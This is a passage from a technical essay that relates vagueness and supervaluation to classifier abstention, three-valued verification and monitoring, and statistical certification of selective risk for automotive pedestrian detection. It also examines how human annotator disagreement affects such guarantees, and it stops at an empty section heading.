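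Checking a sentence against every member has the same form as supervaluation, but the members are candidate states of the road, whereas supervaluation uses candidate meanings of a word. In thick fog, the candidates might be "someone is standing in the lane" and "the lane is empty", and within each candidate, "someone is on the roadway" has the same truth value under every precisification of "on the roadway". For the person at the kerb in daylight, there is only one candidate, and the sentence is true under some precisifications and false under others.

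A specification could cover both by requiring a sentence to hold in every candidate state on every precisification. The perception system would then have to describe states in more detail than the disputed word does. A classifier with only the labels "yes" and "no" can return both labels for the fog and both for the kerb. The planner can still search for an action that is safe in every state those labels leave open.

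Some methods return an empty prediction set for unfamiliar inputs, so the designer has to specify that an empty set counts as an abstention. Otherwise the system would release both "a pedestrian is ahead" and "no pedestrian is ahead", because every sentence trivially holds for every member of an empty set. Fine rules out the equivalent problem for vague words by requiring a nonempty set of precisifications, but nothing guarantees that a classifier's prediction set is nonempty.

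### Three readings of an abstention

When a classifier abstains on "a pedestrian is on the roadway ahead", the third truth value could mean that there is no fact of the matter, that there is a fact but nobody has established it, or only that the system asserts neither answer.

Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.85 that the person in a frame is on the roadway, and it abstains because its threshold for answering "yes" is 0.9. The engineers could retrain the network so that it gives the same frame 0.93, or they could lower the threshold to 0.8 because abstentions cause more problems than expected. Either change turns the abstention into a "yes", although neither the person's position nor the meaning of "on the roadway" has changed.

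If abstention meant there was no fact of the matter, a software update would have created a fact about where someone was standing. Fine holds that the gaps left by vagueness are those that a linguistic decision can close by extending a word's meaning. Adopting a new labelling guide could be such a decision, but retraining on the same kind of labels or changing a threshold is not. If annotators agree that the label applies to someone with one foot on the asphalt, and the network learns from their new labels, its answers change partly because the label's meaning has changed.

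Another difference is that the abstention band stops at exactly 0.9, while the region of borderline cases fades out gradually. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

Treating abstention as an unknown fact explains well why retraining can change whether the system abstains, because a better network can extract more from the same pixels. It explains poorly why the new threshold can do so, since nobody has learned anything about the person in the picture. A defender could reply that how much evidence it takes to know something depends on what is at stake. This is coherent, but it makes "unknown" partly a statement about the consequences of delay. This reading also assumes that there is a fact to be found, which is easy to accept in fog but, at the kerb, requires something like the epistemic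 view of vagueness.

Threshold abstention is best read as declining to assert a sentence, and so it is not a truth value of that sentence. This reading explains why abstention changes with the evidence and with how harmful a mistake would be, since both affect what it is sensible to assert. It also explains how abstention behaves with compound sentences. A careful witness may refuse to call the figure a pedestrian and refuse to call it a cyclist, yet still testify that it was one or the other. The same witness may stand by each of a hundred statements without swearing that all of them are correct.

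Abstention can still appear in a specification. "The classifier abstained on this frame" is either true or false, so an engineer can write ordinary two-valued requirements such as "if the classifier abstains on three frames in a row, the car slows down". In effect this adds the operator "the system releases A" to the language. Fine studies a similar operator, "it is definitely the case that A". Neither operator distributes over "or". The system may release "pedestrian or cyclist" without releasing either label, just as the blob is definitely pink or red without being definitely pink or definitely red. On Fine's account, however, whatever is definitely the case is the case, and if two claims are each definitely the case, so is their conjunction. A system that thresholds probabilities can release a false label, and it can release two claims but withhold their conjunction.

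### Third verdicts already in use

The closest formal precedent treats the middle verdict as a decision. Yao's *A Theory of Three-way Decisions* traces the idea to rough sets, a method for describing a class when the available attributes cannot separate all its members from non-members. The method produces a positive region for acceptance, a negative region for rejection and a boundary region for noncommitment. "Rejection" here means answering "no", not abstaining. According to *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, Yao's list of publications, the boundary stands for abstaining or deferring, and its two thresholds come from the losses attached to the possible decisions, as in Chow's general rule. New evidence or a change in those losses can move a case into or out of the boundary region.

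In model checking, "unknown" has a stricter meaning. A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds throughout a model made up of a system's states and the transitions between them. Many models have too many states to explore, so Bruns and Godefroid let the checker explore some of them and mark every basic proposition in the rest as unknown. Each of those propositions is true or false in the full model, but the checker hasn't reached it. Bruns and Godefroid prove that if the checker returns true or false for the partial model, the answer also holds for every more complete version, so further exploration can change only an answer of "unknown".

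*Generalized Model Checking*, by Bruns and Godefroid, shows that an ordinary two-valued checker can compute these answers in two runs. The pessimistic run counts every unknown proposition and its negation as false, and the optimistic run counts both as true. A property that passes the pessimistic run is true, one that fails the optimistic run is false, and any other is unknown. The method misses some answers because it treats a proposition and its negation as unrelated. If p is unknown, "p or not p" fails the pessimistic run and passes the optimistic one, so the result is "unknown" even though the sentence is true however the model is completed.

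Bruns and Godefroid therefore define a second, "thorough" semantics, on which a property is true if it holds in every completion of the model and false if it holds in none. This is supervaluation with completions in place of precisifications. It gives a definite answer more often than Kleene's tables do, but takes more computation. Software verification also adopted three-valued models. Godefroid (2013), in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, reports that these models can both prove and disprove any property expressible in temporal logic, with the same amount of computation as traditional simplified models that can only prove properties of all runs.

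A runtime monitor watches a single run of a system as it happens, so it can't see how the run will continue. *Monitoring of real-time properties* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2006) defines three verdicts for this setting. The monitor outputs "true" if the property holds however the run continues, "false" if it fails however the run continues, and "inconclusive" otherwise. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, also by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives the example of a rule that a program must not start a new thread before it has finished initialising. The verdict becomes permanently "false" if a thread starts too early, and permanently "true" if initialisation finishes first. Until then, it is "inconclusive".

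These verdicts do not follow Kleene's tables either. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) point out in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that before the first observation, "p" and "not p" are both inconclusive, while "p or not p" is already true. To reach a verdict on a compound, one has to check all possible continuations, as one checks all precisifications in supervaluation.

Some inconclusive verdicts never resolve. However long a monitor watches, it cannot tell whether "Every request is eventually acknowledged" will be satisfied or violated. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a published collection of specifications, 43 could only output "inconclusive" (another passage of the same paper gives 44). "Whenever the classifier abstains, it eventually releases a label" has the same form, so no monitor could ever detect a car violating it. If the rule instead requires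 a label within two seconds, the monitor can report a violation as soon as that time passes without one.

For properties without a deadline, Bauer and colleagues split the middle verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". For example, the property that every request is eventually acknowledged is presumably false while a request is unanswered. An acknowledgement makes it presumably true until the next request arrives. A monitor for the abstention rule would switch between the two verdicts each time the classifier abstained or recovered.

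Model checkers and monitors can make their "true" and "false" permanent because they assume the facts they are given are correct. A classifier's label is only probably correct, and new evidence can replace it with an abstention. For example, a classifier might give a person a score of 0.96 in one frame and answer "yes", then give the same person 0.60 in the next frame and abstain. If an engineer enters abstentions as "unknown" in a three-valued model and the classifier's labels as "true" and "false", any proof about the model depends on those labels being right.

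### Which inferences are safe

An engineer can still draw reliable conclusions from released sentences by tracking the probability of error. Anything that follows from a single released sentence is at least as probable as that sentence. When a conclusion needs several premises, their error probabilities add up in the worst case, so two premises at 95% guarantee only 90%. To guarantee 95% for the conclusion, each of the two must reach 97.5%. When the released sentences come from a non-empty prediction set, their error probabilities don't add up, because every conclusion from them holds whenever the set contains the true state.

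We cannot infer anything about the road from an abstention alone. One classifier might abstain only when somebody is standing half on the kerb, and another only after dusk, yet both can use the same threshold and satisfy the same rules for "and", "or" and "not". To tell them apart, someone has to collect the frames on which each abstained and ask people what they see.

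## Whether risk on accepted inputs can be checked

A tester can compare the classifier's labels with labels people have given to a sample of frames. The wording of the specification's error limit determines what this comparison can establish. The specification might require the correct label on every accepted input. Or it might limit averages over a distribution D, requiring selective risk of at most r and coverage of at least c, with confidence 1 − δ. D represents the conditions the requirement covers, such as daytime driving in one city, with each kind of scene appearing as often as it does there.

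A finite test can support the requirement on average error, but not the requirement that a classifier never mislabel an accepted frame. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 in 10,000 accepted frames. A tester who checks 1,000 accepted frames has a 90% chance of finding no errors. Finding none is still strong evidence against an error rate of 1 in 100, because a classifier with that rate would almost certainly have made an error in 1,000 frames.

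The confidence 1 − δ describes the test, not the probability that the next frame is classified correctly. If δ is 5%, a classifier whose selective risk exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. A tester who certifies many classifiers this way will sometimes certify one that exceeds the limit.

The requirement needs a minimum coverage because a classifier that always abstains makes no errors on accepted inputs. Training can produce such a classifier by accident. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, describes a classifier for security alerts that met its error limit in one training run by never releasing a label. Retraining did not reproduce the failure, but the error limit did not prevent it.

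### How many inputs a test needs

The calculation is simplest when the engineers fix the threshold before the test and the tester draws inputs independently from D. If the true selective risk were r, the chance of seeing n accepted inputs without an error would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of r or more, the tester needs this chance to be at most δ, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

At 95% confidence, this gives the following numbers.

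| Limit on selective risk | Accepted inputs, all correct | Labelled inputs at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 374 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,445 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 3.7 billion |

Errors make the test longer. For the 0.1% limit, the test requires 2,995 accepted inputs if there are no errors, about 4,740 if there is one, and about 6,290 if there are two.

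Coverage needs its own check, but this is easy because the tester only counts how often the classifier accepts and needs no labels. By the inequality Li uses, if the classifier accepts 80% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, its coverage is at least 78.8%, with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident in both the risk and coverage claims together, the tester can allow each only a 2.5% chance of failing, which raises the number of accepted inputs needed for the risk check from 2,995 to 3,688.

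It is impractical to test the 10⁻⁹ limit in the last row of the table this way, although safety requirements for perception can include such a limit. At 10 frames a second, collecting 3.7 billion frames would take about 12 years of continuous driving, and someone would have to check the label on every accepted frame.

The unit of an error rate matters as much as its value. A camera that delivers 10 frames a second delivers 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per frame means 3.6 expected errors an hour. If 10⁻⁴ is the selective risk and coverage is 80%, the expected number is 2.9. Neither rate determines how the errors are spaced. An average of 3.6 an hour could come from isolated wrong frames, which a planner may be able to ignore, or from one run of 36 wrong frames every ten hours. Such a run lasts 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres.

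### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Engineers usually want to use the data to help choose the threshold. Selection with Guaranteed Risk, an algorithm Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017, searches for a threshold that accepts as many inputs as possible while keeping selective risk below a target. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk, a value for δ and calibration data (labelled inputs not used in training).

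1. Sort the calibration inputs by confidence and use the middle one's score as the first threshold.
2. Count the accepted calibration inputs, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the selective risk at this threshold.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat from step 2, halving the range of remaining thresholds each time, and output the last threshold with its bound.

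The bound in step 3 is the solution b of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta'.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true selective risk is b. If the risk were above b, this probability would be less than δ′, so the tester rules out such risks. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′, which is the earlier calculation.

The search computes a bound at each of about log₂ m thresholds, where m is the number of calibration inputs. Any of these bounds could fail, so the algorithm divides δ equally among the steps. With 25,000 calibration inputs there are 15 steps, and each uses δ′ = δ/15. If the confidence score ranks the inputs badly, the final bound can be far above the target, so an engineer has to check the bound rather than assume the search met the target.

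Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with two standard networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They used about 25,000 images for calibration and about 25,000 others for testing, and set δ to 0.001 for 99.9% confidence. The table shows their results for a target risk of 2%. In the "top five" results, an answer counts as correct if the true category is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

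| Network | Correct if the true category is | Coverage on test images | Selective risk on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | in the top five | 59.4% | 1.9% |
| VGG-16 | in the top five | 53.5% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | the top label | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16 | the top label | 23.2% | 1.3% |

The paper's main result, in the first row, is 2% error, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage. A planner that needs a single label would have to use the top-label rows, where the classifier abstains on about three-quarters of the images.

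The published bounds look too tight for the stated confidence. In the main run, the classifier accepted about 14,800 calibration images and mislabelled 1.81% of them. With δ′ = 0.001/15, the equation gives a bound of about 2.3%, not the reported 2.0%. Even without dividing δ, it gives about 2.2%. For a threshold fixed in advance, a bound of 2.0% would hold with roughly 95% confidence. The test risk stayed below 2%, so the threshold worked on the test images, but the 99.9% confidence does not follow from the numbers in the paper.

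Another weakness is that the search uses the same labels to choose thresholds and to compute their bounds. The equation holds for a threshold chosen before anyone looks at the labels, and the proof sketch divides δ among the 15 thresholds the search visits as if they had been chosen that way. It would be more cautious to divide δ among all the thresholds the search could have visited, one for each calibration image, which raises the bound for the headline run to about 2.5%.

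### Thresholds as hypotheses

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, avoid this weakness by listing the candidate thresholds before using the calibration data. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that its selective risk is above the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold keeps the risk within the limit.

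Testing many thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. Engineers order the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and test each at the full δ until one fails. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee covers all the certified thresholds simultaneously, so the engineers can pick the one with the highest coverage.

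In the ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited selective risk to 15%, set δ to 10%, and used 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for checking. They ran it on 100 random splits of the data. The candidate thresholds ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, excluding those that accepted fewer than 25 images. To see why the order of testing matters, suppose that one threshold accepts 4,000 of the 5,000 calibration images and mislabels 540 of them, or 13.5%, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. Fixed-sequence testing would pass this threshold, because 0.004 is below 0.1. The Bonferroni correction would not, because with about a thousand candidates the p-value must be below 0.0001.

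A risk limit low enough for a car makes it harder to choose the order in which to test the thresholds. With a limit of 0.1% and δ = 10%, a threshold that accepts fewer than 2,302 calibration inputs fails even if every label is correct. A sequence that began with the strictest threshold would stop at once and certify nothing. The engineers have to use other data to pick a starting threshold that they expect to accept enough inputs.

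*Learn then Test* can also enforce several limits at once, by using the largest of their p-values for each candidate. This is one way to require a minimum coverage. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Angelopoulos and colleagues set two limits. The system could wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar, and its prediction sets could miss the true label on at most 1% of the rest. With δ at 10%, one of their procedures broke a limit in 10% of the random splits, which is the highest failure rate the certificate allows.

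### When accepted errors are impossible

A designer can rule out accepted errors completely in one setting, noise-free selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed in 2010. Every training label must be correct, and the true labelling rule must belong to a class of functions that the designer has specified. The classifier considers every function in the class that fits all the training labels, and releases a label for an input only when all these functions agree on it. Since the true rule is one of these functions, any label they agree on is correct.

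Suppose the designer knows that "on the roadway" becomes true at some point along a straight line from the shop door to the middle of the lane, but doesn't know where. The training data contain a "no" at 2.1 metres from the door and a "yes" at 2.3 metres, with no examples in between. Every switching point that fits the data lies in that gap, so the classifier abstains inside the gap and never errs outside it. With 99 training positions chosen uniformly at random along the line, the gap covers about 2% of new positions on average.

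How much coverage is lost depends on how many functions the class contains. If it contained every possible function, some of those that fit the training data would output "yes" for any new input and others "no", so the classifier would abstain on everything it had not already seen. A class large enough to include the true rule for pedestrians in photographs is likely to be much closer to this extreme than to the single boundary on a line.

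Neither assumption can be relied on for a camera. Franc and colleagues note that the 2010 method works only when a zero-risk selective classifier exists, and nobody can show that a particular class of networks contains one. The labels are also noisy if two annotators label the person at the kerb differently.

Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption that the true rule is in the class. Their classifier is designed to match the best function in the class on every input it accepts. The region where it abstains shrinks as the training data grow, at a rate that depends on how quickly nearly optimal functions come to agree. Finding these functions exactly is computationally hard, so in practice they use an approximation. The guarantee is also weaker, because the classifier repeats any errors the best function makes on accepted inputs.

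*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) makes the same trade. Its method uses a network that turns each image into a point in space, and admits only classifiers that stay within a fixed limit on how quickly their preference for a label changes from one point to another. If every admissible classifier prefers "pedestrian" on a labelled image by a margin of 2, and the margin can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, then they all prefer "pedestrian" at every point less than 2 units away. The method releases a label when all admissible classifiers agree, which they did for a useful share of the images in tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. Khosravani states that this certifies agreement, not correctness. If the network places a lamp post close to a labelled pedestrian, every admissible classifier will label it a pedestrian.

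### Certificates for more than one number

Several papers from 2026 extend statistical guarantees beyond a single limit on selective risk. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify selective risk and coverage together, along with a minimum for the system's utility, the value of the accepted outputs minus a penalty for abstaining. Their procedure examines a fixed grid of threshold settings and returns the one with the highest guaranteed utility among those that meet both limits. If none does, it returns "infeasible". This result may mean that the classifier is too inaccurate or only that the sample is too small.

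The certificate assumes that the data are independent draws from D, that the loss has a known maximum, and that the sample is large enough for the chosen coverage floor. The engineers must also fix the classifier, its confidence score, the grid and the limits without using the certification data.

Certifying so much at once takes more data. For 35 settings, δ = 5%, a limit of 0.1% on selective risk and a classifier that accepts 80% of inputs, Yu and Liu's formulas require about 32,000 labelled inputs with no accepted errors. The binomial calculation with a Bonferroni correction for 35 thresholds requires about 8,200, but it covers only selective risk with losses of 0 or 1. Yu and Liu's bound also handles graded losses, such as the share of pixels that a system labels wrongly. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes with a label for each pixel, their procedure certified an acceptance rate 22 percentage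 points higher than a standard bound did, but the standard bound did better on ADE20K, another set of labelled scenes.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of missed pedestrians and false alarms as an open problem. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) studies classifiers with a separate error limit for each of two classes. The classifier learns one region of inputs that could be "yes" and another that could be "no", and abstains where they overlap. Training minimises the overlap while keeping the share of each class outside its own region below that class's limit.

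These limits count errors over all inputs of a class, including those on which the classifier abstains. Suppose 1,000 frames contain a pedestrian, and the classifier may wrongly answer "no" on at most 1% of them. It could abstain on 900, answer "no" on 10 and "yes" on 90. This meets the limit, but the classifier mislabels 10% of the pedestrian frames it accepts. A planner that relies on released labels therefore needs a further limit, either on errors among accepted pedestrian frames or on how many pedestrian frames the classifier may abstain on.

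Kalan and colleagues prove that the extra abstention caused by learning from a finite sample shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and that no method can do better in general. The result assumes independent data, a class of functions of limited complexity, and some slack in the error limits unless the classifier makes some of its choices at random. Because the formulas contain an unspecified constant, they describe how performance improves with more data but don't give a number that a tester could certify. The binomial calculation gives such a number for a finished classifier if the tester applies it to one class at a time. Showing that a classifier misses at most 0.1% of pedestrian frames takes 2,995 pedestrian frames without a miss. If pedestrians appear in 1% of frames, a random sample would need about 300,000 frames to include that many.

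Li examines how a measured error rate can fall without the classifier improving. Any such rate depends on a rule for when the system acts and a rule for which outputs count as correct, and Li calls this pair a decision contract. Suppose a classifier would mislabel 50 of 1,000 frames if it had to answer every time, but it abstains on 30 of these and releases the other 20. If the contract also accepts "cyclist" for a pedestrian, because both are vulnerable road users, 10 of the 20 might no longer count as errors. The measured rate would then fall from 50 errors in 1,000 frames to 10, although the classifier has not changed. Of the original 50 errors, 10 are still counted, 30 are deferred and 10 are masked by the coarser label. Li argues that a report should include the masked errors.

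A decision contract can also combine a limit α on errors as a share of all inputs with a minimum coverage ρ. The selective risk, which is the share of released labels that are wrong, is then at most α/ρ. If α is 5% and ρ is 80%, the selective risk is at most 6.25%, and at least 75% of all inputs get a correct label. In Li's certificate, the minimum coverage holds with confidence 1 − δ for the threshold in use, but the error limit holds only on average over the possible calibration samples. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit.

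Li tested the method on security alerts, not camera images. Six language models sorted alerts from three datasets under four error limits, giving 72 combinations, each tested on five random splits. In 65 of the 72, the measured error rate stayed within the limit on every split.

### Abstention on purpose

All these certificates assume that the classifier abstains because it is uncertain, but an operator can also make it abstain. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser and colleagues (2025) study an institution that wants to refuse service to certain people and presents each refusal as caution. Their attack, Mirage, lowers a model's confidence on chosen kinds of input so that its reject rule withholds the answer (as summarized in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025).

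A limit on selective risk does not detect a classifier that withholds correct labels for targeted people, because withholding them adds no accepted errors. A minimum coverage requirement may not detect it either. If the targeted people account for 2% of inputs, rejecting all of those inputs lowers coverage by at most two percentage points.

The proposed check compares confidence with accuracy on a reference dataset. If a model reports 60% confidence on a group of inputs but its top label is right on 95% of them, something has pushed its confidence too low. The operator could send the auditor invented scores, so the check also uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove the scores came from the deployed model without revealing how the model works.

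The check can work only if the reference dataset includes enough of the targeted inputs, and it can't establish why confidence is too low. A network trained on few night scenes might be right about pedestrians in the dark and still report low confidence, even if nobody intended it to mislead. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore supports only the conclusion that abstention was less justified than the reported confidence suggested. This is narrower than the claim in the summary that the method can show that abstention reflects real uncertainty and not malice.

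### What a valid certificate leaves open

Even if the mathematics is sound and the operator is honest, a certificate covers only D. Suppose selective risk is 0.5% by day and 3% at night. If 10% of the accepted test frames show night scenes, the overall risk is 0.75%, which meets a limit of 1%. If half of the accepted frames show night scenes once the car is in use, the risk rises to 1.75%, although the classifier and the kinds of scene have not changed. Yu and Liu make no claim about changed conditions. They point to variants of risk control that give some calibration inputs more weight, but those methods do not yet cover selective risk.

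The best way to handle a changed mix of known conditions is to certify each condition separately. If selective risk is below 1% by day and below 1% at night, it is below 1% for any mix of the two. This doesn't help with conditions that were missing from the test, such as a first snowfall. The specification therefore has to state which conditions the certificate covers, and the car needs a way to recognise that it has left them.

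Dependence between frames reduces the effective sample size. At 10 frames a second, a camera records 2,995 frames in about five minutes, perhaps all on one street with the same few pedestrians. The calculation would treat these frames as 2,995 independent tests, but they might provide only as much evidence as a handful. The tester can instead count larger units, such as encounters with a pedestrian on separate drives. An encounter counts as an error if any accepted frame in it has a wrong label, and the tester needs 2,995 encounters without an error to certify a rate of 0.1%. Errors per encounter are also a more useful measure than errors per frame, since a run of 36 wrong frames in one encounter counts once. Coverage must also be measured by encounter, for example as the share of encounters in which the classifier releases a label in time for the car to stop.

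Reusing the test data weakens the confidence level. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a classifier, all with a selective risk just above the limit, and each version has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 64%. Yu and Liu require separate data sets for training, choosing the settings and certification, and they use the certification set only once.

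A team that expects several attempts can divide δ among them in advance. For 20 attempts at the 0.1% limit, this raises the required number of accepted inputs from 2,995 to 5,989. The correction works if the team learns only that a version failed, because no other information from the test can then influence the next version. If engineers study the failed frames and retrain on them, they need new test data.

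An average can also hide a much higher error rate in one group. If selective risk is 0.1% overall and people in wheelchairs appear in 1% of accepted frames, the classifier could mislabel up to 10% of the accepted frames that show them. The remedy is again to set a separate risk limit for each group, along with a separate minimum coverage. The minimum coverage would also expose an operator who rejects one group on purpose. These limits don't cover groups that nobody thought to name. Each named group also needs its own sample. To certify ten groups at 0.1% with 95% confidence in all ten results, the tester needs 5,296 accepted inputs from each group without an error.

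Finally, every error count depends on the stored labels. If an annotator wrote "no" for the person with one foot on the kerb, a classifier's "yes" counts as an error, but an abstention does not. The same "yes" might have counted as correct if another annotator had labelled the frame.

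## Whether classifiers abstain where people disagree

Measuring selective risk requires a correct label for every accepted input, but a borderline input may not have one. Its stored label then depends on who annotated it.

If classifiers abstained on the images that people dispute, the problem would mostly disappear, because selective risk excludes rejected inputs. To test whether classifiers do this, researchers need many people's judgements of the same image.

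### Thirty disputed images

Suppose a classifier accepts 1,000 images. Its label is clearly right on 960 and clearly wrong on 10. On the other 30, annotators split evenly between "yes" and "no". The selective risk depends on how the tester scores those 30.

| Treatment of the 30 disputed images | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every stored label agrees with the classifier | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
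| The tester leaves them out | 10 of 970 | 1.03% |
| The tester compares each with a randomly chosen annotator | 25 of 1,000 on average | 2.5% |
| Every stored label disagrees with the classifier | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |

With a limit of 2%, the classifier passes in the first two rows and fails in the last two. Testing more images would not narrow this range, because about 3% of them would still be disputed.

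If a different annotator labelled each of the 30 images, about half of the labels would differ from the classifier's answers, and the measured risk would fall between 2% and 3% about 96% of the time. A labelling guide can decide all 30 labels the same way. Suppose every image shows someone with only one foot on the asphalt, and the classifier answers "no" each time. The risk is 4% if the guide counts one foot as enough and 1% if it requires both feet.

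### Fifty-one opinions on each image

The best-known collection of repeated judgements is CIFAR-10H. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the dataset's ten categories, which include "cat", "dog" and "truck". Every 20 images, the researchers included an obvious one to check that the person was paying attention, and they dropped 14 people who failed too many checks. This left 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per image.

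People agreed on most of the images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scored each image by how far the human labels departed from the official one, and more than 80% scored below 0.1. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues estimated how certain we can be about which label has the most support. This certainty was below 99% for 178 images, which is 1.8% of the set, although the paper prints 0.2%. The measure misses some disagreement, because a split of 35 votes to 15 leaves almost no doubt about the winner even though 30% of people chose another label.

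Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained in the usual way, with one label per image, did not reproduce human uncertainty. A network could choose the same top label as most people and still be far more or far less confident than they were. Networks trained on the full spread of human labels for each image matched human uncertainty more closely. They were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which should help a reject rule that uses confidence.

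Disputed labels matter more as classifiers improve. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* also reports that, as accuracy rose, the remaining errors fell increasingly on images with uncertain labels. One network in a 2026 study of CIFAR-10H was 98.1% accurate, which means about 190 errors per 10,000 images. That is close to the 178 images that Stutz and colleagues identified. The two sets of images may not be the same, but disputed labels could account for much of the measured error at this level of accuracy.

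### Whether confidence tracks disagreement

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' confidence with human labels. A network is calibrated if 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. When people disagree, "right" can mean matching the majority or matching a randomly chosen annotator.

The standard way to calibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A larger T makes the network less confident. Tao and colleagues chose T using 5,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 5,000. The table shows the average gap between a network's confidence and how often its label matched a randomly chosen annotator's.

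| Network | Gap when T is fitted to majority labels | Gap when T is fitted to all human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.5% | 0.9% |

For ResNet-50, fitting the temperature T to the majority labels gave 2.03, and fitting it to the full set of human labels gave 3.18. In a two-label problem, that change would lower the confidence on an image from 97% to about 90%, so a classifier with a 95% threshold would start to abstain on it. But with two labels, temperature scaling never changes the order of the images by confidence. If the designer fixes the coverage, the classifier rejects the same images as before. Better calibration therefore does not show that the classifier rejects the images people disagree about.

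The evidence on the ranking itself is weaker. Tao and colleagues tested a method that computes a separate T for each image from the network's raw scores, and it did no better than a single T. They attribute this to model uncertainty being "only weakly correlated with annotator disagreement". They also explain another method's success by calling model uncertainty a broadly reliable proxy for disagreement. Both statements can be true because the second method uses only the network's average confidence over the whole dataset. A network can be unsure roughly as often as people disagree, but on different images. The first method's failure is not strong evidence of such a mismatch, however, because Tao and colleagues fitted it to majority labels, which they show to be a poor target for any method.

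All of these experiments measure confidence. A direct test of abstention would compare the rejected images with the disputed ones. Suppose that people dispute 200 of 10,000 images and the classifier rejects 500. If rejection were unrelated to disagreement, the classifier would reject about 10 of the disputed images and label the other 190. Even if it rejected all 200, the other 300 rejected images would be ones that people agree about. A report on abstention should therefore give both the share of disputed images that the classifier rejects and the share of rejected images that people dispute.

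### When dermatologists disagree

Experts disagree much more often about skin conditions than people do about cats and trucks. Stutz and colleagues studied classifiers that use photographs to choose among 419 conditions. For each case, several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought plausible. The usual procedure gives a first choice full weight, a second choice one-half and a third choice one-third, then treats the condition with the most total weight as the correct label.

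Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of weights for the possible conditions, all consistent with the dermatologists' rankings. They then scored the classifiers against the condition with the most weight in each set. In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a cancer. One classifier left melanoma out of its three suggestions, which included the leading condition in only 70% of the sets. Another suggested both conditions and included the leading one every time. If a vote had settled on hemangioma, both classifiers would have counted as correct.

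The leading condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. Measured accuracy, the share of cases in which a classifier's three suggestions included the leading condition, varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. Scoring against a single voted label usually overstated accuracy. The 4 points may understate the problem, because each draw varies the cases separately and many of the changes cancel out. A new convention for diagnosing one common condition would instead shift many cases in the same direction.

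Coarser labels only partly resolve disagreement. When Stutz and colleagues grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, the experts' rankings still left the risk level uncertain in many cases.

Disagreement also weakens the guarantees for prediction sets. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) used 1,949 skin cases and built sets to contain the voted label 73% of the time. The sets contained a diagnosis drawn at random, in proportion to the experts' weights, only 62% of the time. Some sets left out melanoma even though experts had listed it. The proposed remedy is to draw several labels for each calibration case in the same way. With ten labels per case, the sets contained the randomly drawn diagnosis 73% of the time, but their average size grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. For a yes/no classifier that releases a label only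 when the set contains exactly one, larger sets mean more abstentions.

This remedy performs better than its proof guarantees. With several labels per case, the proof guarantees only 46% at this setting, because it subtracts the tolerated miss rate of 27% twice. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a different construction that uses all the labels and restores the 73% guarantee.

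### Three ways to repair the requirement

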